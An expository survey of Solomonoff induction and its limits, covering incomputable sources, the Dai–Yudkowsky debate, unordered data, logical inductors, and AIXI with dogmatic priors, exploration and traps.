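There are more numbers between 0 and 1 than programs, so most of these numbers have digits that no program can compute. If a coin's bias θ is one of them, M has no hypothesis for that coin, and Solomonoff's bound does not apply.

The learner still predicts well because Laplace's rule predicts well and has a short program. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, prove that Laplace's rule gives any string of n flips at least 1/(n+1) times the probability that the true coin gives it.

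To see why, let C be the number of n-bit strings with s ones. Laplace's rule gives each possible number of ones the same probability, 1/(n+1), and divides it equally among the strings with that number, so each of these C strings has probability 1/((n+1)C). The true coin also gives all C strings the same probability, which can't exceed 1/C because their probabilities can't add up to more than one. The coin's probability for any n-bit string is therefore at most n+1 times the probability Laplace's rule gives it.

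Laplace's rule therefore loses at most log₂(n+1) bits more than a predictor given the exact value of θ. M loses at most a constant number of bits more than Laplace's rule, so its excess loss over the predictor given θ also grows no faster than log n.

| Flips | Limit on the extra loss, leaving out the constant | Extra loss per flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.7 bits | 0.067 bits |
| 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 0.0013 bits |
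| 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 0.00002 bits |

On average, the total extra loss is lower, at about half of log₂ n bits. After a million flips, the frequency of ones determines θ only to within about 0.001, so only the first ten or so binary digits of θ matter. M includes hypotheses with those digits, and they predict the flips almost as well as the exact bias would. Later flips make further digits matter, adding about half a bit of loss each time the number of flips doubles. The extra loss eventually stops growing if a short program computes θ. It grows forever if no program does, but the average per flip still tends to zero.

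In the strongest sense, predicting well requires agreeing with the source even about events arbitrarily far in the future. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) notes that the set of all coins is already too large for any predictor to do this on every coin. A predictor that knew a coin's probability θ of landing on one would be certain of the event that the long-run frequency of ones equals θ. Such events exclude one another for different values of θ, and there are uncountably many values, so no single predictor can give all the events positive probability.

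### Reliable if the source is computable, optimal whatever it is

Only one of the two meanings of "universal" is guaranteed to hold for the coin with an incomputable bias. The guarantee of *reliability*, that the predictions converge to the true probabilities, does not cover this coin because it requires the true source to be one of the hypotheses. *Optimality* still holds. For any computable rival ρ with weight w in the mixture, dominance gives M(x) ≥ w · ρ(x). Taking logarithms shows that M's log loss exceeds ρ's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. Neither step requires an assumption about the source.

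Sterkenburg compares optimality with an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method can. Optimality comes close to this, but it limits only the total loss. Sterkenburg points out that it doesn't guarantee that M's predictions converge on every sequence where some rival's do.

An optimal learner can also do very badly, but only where every computable predictor does badly too. On the earlier incomputable sequence, which always takes the bit less likely under M, M loses at least n bits on the first n symbols. Because M is optimal, every computable predictor must lose at least n bits minus a constant, so none can beat coin-flip guessing by more than a constant.

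The guarantee also depends on measuring success by log loss. In the online thread *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), the computer engineer Wei Dai considered the same sequence in a game where each correct bet scores a point. The learner always bets on the bit to which it gives the higher probability, so it loses every bet. The rule "always bet on 0" wins whenever the learner bets on 1. This happens infinitely often, because otherwise the sequence would eventually consist only of ones, and the learner would start betting on 1. The simple rule's lead over the learner therefore grows without limit.

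Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied that the theorem concerns log loss. He expected M's probabilities to approach one half on such a sequence, so that M would lose only a finite amount more than a predictor that treated the bits as coin flips. This defends the theorem but doesn't refute Dai's example, because optimal log loss does not guarantee a good record of bets when an opponent more powerful than any computer chooses the sequence.

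### Sources on which the errors never stop

A source is *stationary* if each string has the same probability of appearing at every position. All coins are stationary, whether or not a program can compute their biases. Ryabko and Hutter report two results from a 1988 paper by Boris Ryabko. He constructed a predictor whose average error tends to zero on every stationary source, but he showed that no predictor's error at individual steps tends to zero on all of them.

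An example shows why averages behave better than single steps. Suppose someone has flipped a coin to make an endless list of bits. At each step, a source prints a stop sign with probability 1/2, and otherwise prints the next bit from the list. After each stop sign, it goes back to the beginning of the list. A predictor soon learns the first few bits, because the source keeps returning to them. But whenever a run between stop signs is longer than any before it, the source reaches a bit the predictor has never seen, and nothing so far indicates whether it is a 0 or a 1.

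In a million steps, the longest run typically has about 20 bits, so the unknown bits add about 20 bits of log loss in total. The average loss per step tends to zero, but longer runs keep occurring, so the bad predictions never stop. If a program can generate the list, M learns it and its errors tend to zero, but most lists have no such program.

Ryabko's predictor is computable, so M, being optimal, has the same average success on stationary sources. But *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary predictor exists* (2015) concludes that no predictor can succeed, on average, on every process where some stationary predictor does. M's optimality depends on giving each rival predictor a positive weight, and there are few enough computable predictors to do this but too many stationary ones.

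### A random sequence on which M fails

Even for a fair coin, convergence with probability one allows exceptions. Some are harmless. If the coin happened to produce ones forever, the learner would predict ones, which would be an advantage. Hutter and Muchnik consider a more troubling exception, a sequence that looks perfectly random. A *Martin-Löf random* sequence passes every statistical test in a very broad, computable class. In terms of M, a sequence is random for a source if the probability M assigns to each beginning of the sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the probability the source assigns to it.

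They prove that at least one version of M fails to converge to one half on some sequence that is random for a fair coin. The proof averages any version of M with a specially constructed semimeasure. The average is also a universal prior because it keeps at least half of the original's dominance. On one particular random sequence, at least one of these two priors misses the true probability by some fixed amount on a share of bits that never shrinks to zero.

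Both priors are still optimal on that sequence. They sometimes give the bit that occurs too much probability and sometimes too little, so the gains and losses in log loss largely cancel. A bound on the total loss therefore doesn't imply that the predicted probabilities get closer to the true ones.

Hutter and Muchnik did not know whether every version of M fails to converge on some random sequence. The failure hardly matters in practice, because the chance that a fair coin produces such a sequence is zero. But the mixture over all computable probability distributions converges on every random sequence, which gives some support to Sterkenburg's suggestion that anyone who accepts an incomputable standard might as well choose that simpler mixture.

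### A box that solves the halting problem

Suppose someone finds a box that takes a program as input and outputs 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever. No program can do this correctly for every input. People could still test the box on programs that take years to halt and on programs they can prove never halt. If it got thousands of such cases right, they might start to believe that it solves the halting problem.

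The hypothesis that the box is right about every program is not semi-computable, so it has zero weight in M's mixture, and no evidence can change that. Laplace's rule also gives zero weight to "ones forever", and we can fix that by giving the hypothesis some weight, but doing the same here would produce a prior that is no longer semi-computable. Dai sees no reason to assume that the universe is computable, and thinks a truly universal prior should allow for the possibility that it isn't.

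But M can predict the box's answers well without giving a high probability to the box always being right. Suppose the testers give the box a million input programs in a fixed order. A program can print all the answers if it has the number of inputs and the number of them that halt. It runs all the inputs in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest must run forever. The two numbers take at most about 50 bits, so M's total log loss on the million answers is at most about 50 bits plus a constant. M therefore gives almost every correct answer a high probability.

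Yudkowsky's more general reply to Dai is that the learner is meant to beat any computable way of assigning probabilities to the universe, not to assume that the universe is computable. If human reasoning is computable, then so is human reasoning about incomputable boxes, and the mixture contains it. People who come to believe in the box therefore can't out-predict the learner by more than a constant.

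Dai accepted this for prediction, as long as the person is computable. But the constant could be very large, because it depends on the length of a program that reasons as the person does. If that program is a billion bits long, the theorem allows the learner to lose a billion more bits than the person. That is more than anyone could lose by guessing the answers of a box they consult a few million times. The 50-bit limit doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't refer to a person.

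Dai also suggested that people might connect themselves to the box and start "thinking uncomputable thoughts", and so no longer be computable rivals. An advocate can reply that if the learner sees the box's answers too, its mixture includes every computable way of using them. For example, if a second box gives the same answers, a short program can predict the second by copying the first. This reply doesn't work if people can consult the box in private, because they have information the learner lacks.

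### Bets that depend on what the source is

Dai's stronger objection is that believing the box solves the halting problem may affect what someone should do, even if it doesn't improve their prediction of the next answer. Dai argues that people can reason about probabilities they can't calculate, and may be able to prove that one choice is better than another without knowing the expected value of either.

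His example uses the *busy beaver* numbers. In one common version, BB(n) is the longest time any halting program of size n can run, and it grows faster than any computable function. Suppose a sequence consists of runs of ones of lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, separated by single zeros. In each round, a player bets on the next bit. A bet on 0 earns one point if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 earns 2^(−100) points whichever bit comes.

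People who know how the sequence is defined can't calculate the lengths of the later runs, but they can tell that the runs soon become enormous. Dai argues that, after the first few rounds, they do best by always betting on 1. Betting on 0 until a zero appears would lose them far more than one point.

The learner bets on 0 whenever it assigns 0 a probability above 2^(−100). As with the unbroken run of ones, this probability spikes after simple numbers of symbols, such as twice the length of the previous run. Once the runs are long, no zeros come at these points, because the true run lengths are too complex. The learner gives up 2^(−100) points with each mistaken bet, and these mistakes never stop, so its deficit grows without limit.

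This sequence meets Yudkowsky's request for a case without an opponent more intelligent than the learner, since nothing in it responds to the learner's bets. The practical loss is negligible because each mistake loses almost nothing and the sequence would outlast any possible observer. Dai also proposed slower-growing sequences in case the mistakes seemed too rare to matter. The example still shows that M's optimality in log loss does not extend to every set of payoffs. Hutter's bound on bets also covers other payoffs within fixed limits, but it applies to computable sources, and the busy beaver sequence is not computable.

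### Berry's paradox and the search for a final prior

Dai argues that even a larger prior, one that includes hypotheses about incomputable sources, could not be final. His argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twelve words". The phrase has eleven words, so it seems to define a number that, by its own description, nobody can define in so few words.

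Dai takes any probability distribution P and considers the first object, in some fixed order, to which P gives a probability below an extremely small threshold. His threshold is one divided by a number too large to write out, but a larger one can illustrate the argument. Suppose P gives each number n the weight 2^(−K(n)), and the threshold is 2^(−1,000). The object is then "the smallest number whose shortest program exceeds 1,000 bits", a description that takes about 500 bits as ordinary text. If Occam's razor means that things with short descriptions deserve a reasonably high probability, P gives this number far too low a probability. The same argument works against any replacement for P.

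An advocate of M can answer that the description is not a program. Nobody can use it to calculate the number, because that would require computing K, and M is only guaranteed to give weight to things that short programs can produce. This answer is consistent, but it relies on the restriction to programs, which Dai questions. If incomputable devices might exist, one of them could produce the number.

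Abram Demski, another participant in the thread, suggested that the object might not be well defined, because its description refers to every level of definition at once. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a sufficiently powerful formal language can't define its own notion of truth, which leads to a hierarchy of languages, each able to describe the ones below it. Dai replied that for any particular well-defined P, the object is also well defined, at most one level above P. So the argument doesn't need to refer to all levels at once.

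Demski also doubted that description length alone should determine probability. In response, Dai gave a version of the argument that uses only dominance. He constructs a second distribution, P′, that gives a moderate probability to a series of objects to which P gives smaller and smaller probabilities. The ratio of P′ to P on these objects is unbounded, so P doesn't dominate P′. This resembles the diagonal argument against computable predictors, but it applies to any definable prior and doesn't rely on simplicity.

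The argument therefore rules out a prior that dominates every definable alternative. It doesn't show that any other prior would be better than M, because the same objection applies to each of them. Demski added that anyone using a larger prior would have to approximate it with a computation, whose predictions could not beat M's by more than a constant.

That answer doesn't single out M either. Demski pointed out that some incomputable priors dominate M, including one proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. These priors also meet Yudkowsky's requirement of keeping up with every computable reasoner. One argument for M is that a program can approach its predictions in the limit, but not those of Schmidhuber's prior. But Demski noted that a program could still approximate parts of Schmidhuber's prior by searching for proofs, and he asked whether this would differ significantly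 from approximating M.

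## Questions that are not about the next symbol

Solomonoff claimed in 1964 that almost every induction problem amounts to extending a sequence, which depends on recoding other problems as sequences. For example, to fit a curve through the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), one can write 1, 1, 2, 4, 3, 9, 4 and ask for the next number. Hutter treats curve fitting and classification this way. Sterkenburg grants that sequence prediction might itself deserve the name "universal", to the extent that other learning problems can be coded into it.

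Any data on a computer are already a sequence of bits, but the learner outputs only a probability for what comes next. Recoding a question as sequence prediction fails if the answer never appears in the sequence, or if writing the data down as a sequence changes the question.

### Examples in no particular order

In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) distinguished extending a sequence from extending an unordered set, such as a collection of grammatical sentences. His third kind of problem is to answer a new question given an unordered set of question-answer pairs, such as descriptions of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous.

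Listing the members of a set puts them in an order. Suppose someone draws ten different words at random from a dictionary and sorts them alphabetically before giving them to a learner. One of the learner's hypotheses is that the words are independent draws, and the other is that they are independent draws that the source sorts in batches of ten. Ten words can be ordered in 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways, so the sorted list is about 3.6 million times as probable under the second hypothesis. If the sorting instruction adds 15 bits to the program, the learner favours the sorting hypothesis by about 110 to one.

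The learner then expects the eleventh word to start a new sorted batch, so it gives a probability of about 0.99 to a word from the first half of the dictionary. For a new random draw, the right probability is 1/2. The learner found a real pattern in the list, but that pattern came from the person who sorted the words. Shuffling the words would probably remove the pattern, but M can still give different predictions for two shuffles of the same set.

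Solomonoff's remedy is a mixture that ignores order. Each hypothesis j gives every string D a probability Pⱼ(D) that doesn't depend on the other strings, and

P(D₁, ..., Dₙ) = the sum, over all hypotheses j, of w(j) · Pⱼ(D₁) · ... · Pⱼ(Dₙ).

The order of the strings makes no difference because the factors can be multiplied in any order. If a k-bit program describes the source, the expected total of the squared errors over all symbols is less than k ln 2. For a grammar with a 1,000-bit description, the limit is 693. Over 10,000 sentences of 50 symbols each, that limit averages about 0.0014 per symbol.

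Like Laplace's rule on the sequence 010101..., this learner misses patterns in the order of its data. It can't detect a trend, such as sentences getting longer over time, because all its hypotheses treat the examples as independent. Whoever uses it has to decide in advance that the order of the examples carries no information.

M isn't given the information that the order of the list doesn't matter, but a long enough list can make up for this. Once we add separators between the strings, the order-blind mixture is one of M's hypotheses, so by dominance M's total log loss on the list exceeds the mixture's by at most a constant, whatever the order. But ten words may be far too few to make up for that constant.

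Solomonoff's solution for question-answer pairs works the same way, except that each hypothesis gives the probability of an answer given its question. He considers a learner that has become good at algebra questions and suddenly gets questions about linguistics. He explains that the k ln 2 limit still holds because a source that can answer both has a much longer description, which makes k larger. This is correct, but someone who trusts the learner because of its record in algebra would get no warning.

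He also suggests giving the learner prior knowledge by modifying the universal machine so that useful concepts have short codes. Hutter's advice to put such knowledge before the data doesn't carry over directly, because an unordered set has no beginning. The order-blind mixture would treat the background knowledge as more examples from the same source.

### A prior over priors

In Nathan Young's *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, the learner has a prior over universal machines, called a *hyperprior*, and uses a set of example strings to infer which machine suits them. Each machine assigns a probability to each string separately, and the learner multiplies the machine's weight by these probabilities. Suppose two machines start with equal weights, and the first gives every string in the set 16 times the probability the second does. After three strings, the first machine has 16³ = 4,096 times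 the weight of the second, whatever the order of the strings.

On a single sequence, this learner still has an ordinary Solomonoff prior, so it differs from ordinary Solomonoff induction only when there are several strings. The paper shows that if the machine for the true source has weight h, the learner's total log loss on the whole dataset exceeds the source's by at most −log₂ h bits. If that limit is 1,000 bits, the average excess across a million strings is at most a thousandth of a bit per string, and it tends to zero as the dataset grows.

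The total excess has no such fixed limit when the source is not a universal machine, and most sources are not. A hyperprior restricted to universal machines gives these sources no weight of their own. The paper proposes running the source on a universal machine and counting the length of the extra code once. But the learner starts afresh with each string, so if the code is ten bits long, the guarantee for that machine gets ten bits weaker with every string. The average excess still tends to zero, because some universal machines imitate the source on all but a tiny share of random inputs, and the learner's weight gradually moves to such machines.

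The paper also considers giving weight to all machines, which restores the fixed limit. With machines as the hypotheses, the formula is then essentially Solomonoff's 2003 mixture, which ignores the order of the data.

The paper's larger claim, that this is the ideal way to learn from unordered sequences, relies on an unproven assumption. By de Finetti's theorem, an order-blind learner predicts like a mixture of independent sources, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the mixture is computable whenever the learner is. Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved that it is for sequences of real numbers, and Young assumes a similar result for semi-computable semimeasures over strings. If the assumption is false, some order-blind learners may not have the form that the paper calls ideal. The error limit would still hold, because it follows from dominance.

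Recoding unordered data as a list shifts the difficulty to deciding whether order matters. The learner may treat the list's order as evidence, and if it is designed to ignore order, someone has to decide that this is appropriate.

### Finding out what produced the data

Young's main concern about both his own model and Solomonoff's is that they evaluate hypotheses "only by their outputs". This matters to someone who wants to know what produced the data.

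Suppose a sealed box displays 010101.... A 12-bit program simulates a box with one clock inside, and a 15-bit program simulates a box with two clocks that take turns. Both programs print 010101... forever, so each symbol multiplies their weights by the same likelihood, and the ratio of the weights never changes.

| Symbols seen | Odds, one clock to a fair coin | Odds, one clock to two clocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
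| 0 | 1 to 2,048 | 8 to 1 |
| 11 | 1 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 20 | 512 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 2^989 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The odds of 8 to 1 come entirely from the program lengths, so on a universal machine that swaps the two lengths, they are 1 to 8 forever. When the choice of machine favoured a break after 01010101, the ninth symbol revealed the error, but a learner that is wrong about the clocks will never see a symbol that reveals it. All Solomonoff learners eventually predict the display correctly, but they may permanently disagree about what is in the box.

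The prior doesn't determine the weights of the hypotheses uniquely. M is one of the hypotheses in its own mixture, so we can halve every weight and give the other half of the total to M. Each string's probability is unchanged, and so is every prediction, but "repeat 01" now has half its former weight. If we read the weights as degrees of belief in explanations, we therefore get two different degrees of belief in "repeat 01" from the same predictor.

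Hutter holds that the purpose of learning is to make good predictions, which he measures by profit or loss. A learner can calculate the probability of the next symbol directly, without first identifying a true or causal model. A defender of this *predictivist* view can add that nothing testable is lost. If someone opens the box, what they see becomes part of the sequence, and the learner can tell the two programs apart because they print different things. If nobody ever opens it, the number of clocks doesn't affect anything the learner will observe.

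People often need answers that no later observation will check. A court may have to decide which of two people fired a shot when both accounts fit all the evidence there will ever be. The judges aren't trying to predict further evidence. A predictivist can correctly reply that the court can't do better than its prior either. But the court needs a good reason for that prior, and a guarantee about prediction doesn't provide one.

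Causes raise a further problem, because "testable" can mean that somebody does the test or only that somebody could. Suppose the data are daily records of a barometer and the weather. In one program, low air pressure moves the needle and brings the storm. In another, the needle itself brings the storm. If nobody ever holds the needle still, both programs can print the same records forever, even though they imply different results for that test. The predictivist reply covers only tests whose results enter the sequence, but someone deciding whether to hold the needle needs to know the result beforehand. A learner that chooses its own actions faces this problem constantly.

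Solomonoff's question-answer format helps with some of these cases. One use he lists is "the identification problem", in which the questions are inputs to an unknown device and the answers are its outputs. "What happens if someone holds the needle?" can be one of these questions, and the learner can answer it well after seeing enough similar interventions. But the solution is still a probability distribution over outputs, so it doesn't determine what is inside the device.

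Recoding can also work for hidden facts that sometimes come to light. If people have opened 100 similar boxes and found one clock in each of 90, the learner can predict what they would find in the next. Recoding doesn't help with facts that never enter the record, even indirectly.

### A far digit of π

A person can also be uncertain about a question despite having all the information needed to answer it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Unlike the result of a hidden coin toss, the digit can be worked out by calculation alone. Until someone does the calculation, it seems reasonable to assign a probability of about 10% to the digit being 7.

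Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a mathematically determined digit. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Any statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Some researchers have proposed applying the rule only after someone proves the implication, but that doesn't determine what the probability should be before the proof.

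Recoding the problem as a sequence doesn't help. If Solomonoff's learner sees the digits of π in order, it soon gives most of its weight to programs that print π. It has unlimited computing power, so it can run them to predict the next digit with near certainty. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit could copy the learner only by calculating it. M can also predict answers to other mathematical questions, as with the box that solves the halting problem, but a reasoner with limited time can't work out from its predictions how uncertain to be.

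One alternative is to put a prior directly on the statements of arithmetic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show that no formula of arithmetic can define a prior that gives every arithmetical truth a probability of 1. If one could, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski proved impossible. If the prior must instead give probability 1 to every provable statement, arithmetic can define some such priors, but no program can compute one.

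### Prices for unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this obstacle by requiring probabilities to improve over time but not to be consistent on any particular day. They describe a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every statement, and a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proven theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem with a proof of up to n characters.

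Traders use past and current prices to decide what to buy and sell. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share each day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and each later share earns a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The price is unreasonable because it lets the trader's profit grow without limit.

A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings have a fixed lower limit but no upper limit. The possible values are what the holdings would be worth under each assignment of true and false that agrees with the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and with the theorems published so far. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

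Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their program combines the traders into a single large trader, including more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this trader has almost nothing to gain. To make this possible, they require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would then profit at any price. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price.

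This condition implies that each price converges and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. It also implies that logical inductors learn patterns before proofs are available. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. The statements "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" are easy to write down but take ever longer to prove as n grows. The price of the nth statement on day n still tends to $1. Otherwise a trader could buy these shares whenever they were cheap, wait for the proofs, and profit this way forever.

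For π, the theorem covers digits at positions that grow too quickly for any trader to calculate the digits in time. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, and no efficient trader can pick out a group with a different share of 7s, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. The assumption about π is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

Logical inductors keep the strengths of Solomonoff's learner. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that logical inductors also perform universal induction on observations "given enough time to think". In the limit, the inductors' prices dominate M. This doesn't conflict with the diagonal argument against computable universal predictors, because a program can compute the prices on any given day but not their limit.

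*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of limited reasoning. Its example is a program that has to judge whether another program will cooperate before the search for a proof has finished.

### What the prices do not guarantee

The guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody knows how long that is. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A logical inductor could therefore give a 7 at the 87,653rd place a probability of 99% for the first million days, unless someone ruled out such prices separately. Similarly, the choice of universal machine can make Solomonoff's learner predict anything after a short string.

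Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently, and its known convergence rates are poor. It also doesn't select which statements to work on, so it can't focus its computation on the one digit that somebody needs. Their definition of an efficient trader is a choice, and stricter time limits on traders would produce faster logical inductors that miss more patterns.

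Logical inductors also can't always generalise from instances to a law, whereas Solomonoff's learner becomes ever more certain of "ones forever" as the run of ones grows. Suppose the axioms can prove, for each particular input, that the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2, but can't prove the general statement that it does so on every input. The prices of the particular statements tend to $1, but the price of the general statement stays below some bound less than $1, even though it is true. No algorithm of this kind can avoid the problem entirely. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if a program can approximate a reasoner's beliefs and those beliefs become consistent in the limit, the reasoner can't also become certain of every true law by checking its instances.

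## Choices that decide what the learner observes

A passive predictor sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted. An agent's actions affect which data it observes, so an agent that avoids an action because of a false belief may never see the data that would correct that belief.

Suppose an agent can stay where it is or leave. Staying yields a reward of 0.1 per step. Leaving yields 1 per step from then on, but the agent assigns this true hypothesis a prior probability of only 0.05. It assigns the other 0.95 to the hypothesis that leaving yields nothing. The agent therefore values leaving at 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05 per step, half the reward for staying, so it stays. Both hypotheses predicted the reward of 0.1 that it then receives, so their probabilities don't change, and the agent makes the same choice at the next step. After a million steps, it has missed 900,000 units of reward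 and still assigns the true hypothesis a probability of 0.05.

A spectator with the same prior who watched someone else leave would lose about 4.3 bits on the first reward of 1 and predict perfectly after that. The agent that stays correctly predicts every reward it receives, so it loses no bits and its predictions satisfy every limit on total prediction error.

The agent stays because leaving is irreversible under the false hypothesis. Suppose instead that, under this hypothesis, leaving pays nothing for one step and the agent can then return. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, leaving once is worth the same as a constant reward of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1355 per step. This is more than the 0.1 from staying, so the agent leaves and immediately discovers its mistake.

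### An agent with a universal prior

Hutter introduced *AIXI* in 2000 as an agent counterpart to Solomonoff's learner. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses, or *environments*, are programs that read the actions so far and produce the next observation and reward, and it gives shorter programs more weight. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all its hypotheses. It discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite. Like M's predictions, AIXI's choices are incomputable.

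Part of Solomonoff's guarantee carries over to AIXI, which learns to predict the results of its own actions with a small total number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* points out that AIXI generally doesn't learn the value of actions it does not take. In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI would eventually perform as well as possible, at least on average over time, in every computable environment.

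### Machines on which almost any policy looks best

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Leike and Hutter, shows that the problem is much worse. For any computable policy, there is a choice of universal machine under which AIXI follows that policy as long as its expected future reward stays above a small chosen threshold ε.

The construction of such a machine starts with a policy, such as "always stay", and an environment that depends on whether the agent follows it. While the agent follows the policy, the environment behaves exactly as the ordinary universal mixture predicts. After the first departure, it gives reward 0 forever. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/(1+ε) and the ordinary mixture the remaining ε/(1+ε). This prior is still universal because every environment keeps a positive weight.

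As long as the agent obeys the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. Departing from the policy has an expected value of at most ε/(1+ε), because the punishing environment then gives no reward and no environment gives more than 1 per step. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects obedience to yield more than ε. With ε = 1/19, the two weights are 0.95 and 0.05, as in the opening example.

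Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*. Their construction relies on the mixture being one of its own hypotheses, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives one that doesn't. It pairs every environment with a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the chosen policy but punishes any departure from it, and gives the twin far more weight.

A dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI expect punishment if it deviates from a particular policy, can spoil even sequence prediction. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. That policy earns an average reward of 1/3, so AIXI keeps following it and does worse than random guessing. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, later punishment doesn't affect its choices, and it predicts well.

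Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine can run an ordinary machine's programs with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is five bits for ε = 1/19. A predictor that uses the dogmatic machine therefore has at most about five bits of extra log loss over the whole sequence, but an agent that uses it can lose 0.9 units of reward at every step forever.

A rule that accepts only machines with short compilers would not exclude this dogmatic machine. The ordinary machine can imitate it using a program that describes the policy and ε, and "always stay" is a very short policy. An advocate can still answer that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural.

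The same construction undermines attempts to show that AIXI is the best possible agent. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI. If the measure uses another machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can also score close to the minimum when the measure uses an ordinary machine.

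Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including AIXI, is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Wherever two policies first choose different actions, some computable environment gives reward 1 forever after the first policy's choice and 0 forever after the second's, and another does the reverse. Neither policy can therefore do at least as well as the other in every environment.

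### Making the agent explore

The usual remedy is to make the agent try actions that don't look best. *Thompson sampling* draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. In the opening example, each draw has a 5% chance of picking the hypothesis that leaving yields 1. The agent leaves after 20 draws on average, and the chance that it has left within 100 draws is 99.4%.

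Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that Thompson sampling works for any countable class of environments that includes the true one. The gap between the agent's expected reward and the best it could get from its current position tends to zero on average. The prior affects how long this takes, but a dogmatic prior can no longer prevent it.

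Other methods explore more deliberately. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, use optimism, where the agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis not yet ruled out. Their result covers finite classes of environments and some infinite ones. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about its environment. In every computable environment, its gap to optimal performance tends to zero with probability one, provided it plans only a limited distance ahead. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) had proved this guarantee impossible for agents that never act at random. It also showed that no computable agent can meet even the weaker, averaged form of the guarantee.

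Exploration can lose more reward than it gains, even when every mistake is reversible. An example adapted from Leike and colleagues has 101 buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 100 presses, an agent that always presses the first button misses one unit of reward in total. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 buttons before it finds the best one, so it misses about 50 units.

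### Traps

If the agent in the opening example was right that leaving ends all reward, the Thompson sampler still leaves, after 20 draws on average, and never receives another reward. The two versions of the world produce identical data until the agent leaves, so no policy can do well in both. If the prior probabilities are reasonable, staying is the better choice. The agent that stayed when leaving would have given a reward of 1 reasoned correctly from a bad prior.

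The definition of success used in these theorems does not capture the difference, because it compares the agent with the best policy *from its current position*. In a trap where no action earns any reward, no action is better than another, so the agent counts as optimal whatever it does. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an agent with such a guarantee has to explore all the traps because they might contain hidden treasure.

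They also consider *regret*, the total reward an agent misses compared with following the best policy from the start. They prove that Thompson sampling's regret per step tends to zero, but only with suitable discounting and in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Recovery matters because one trap can make regret grow in proportion to time.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents with the strong guarantee of asymptotic optimality, which holds with probability one in every computable environment. They show that if the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever, any event either happens eventually or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

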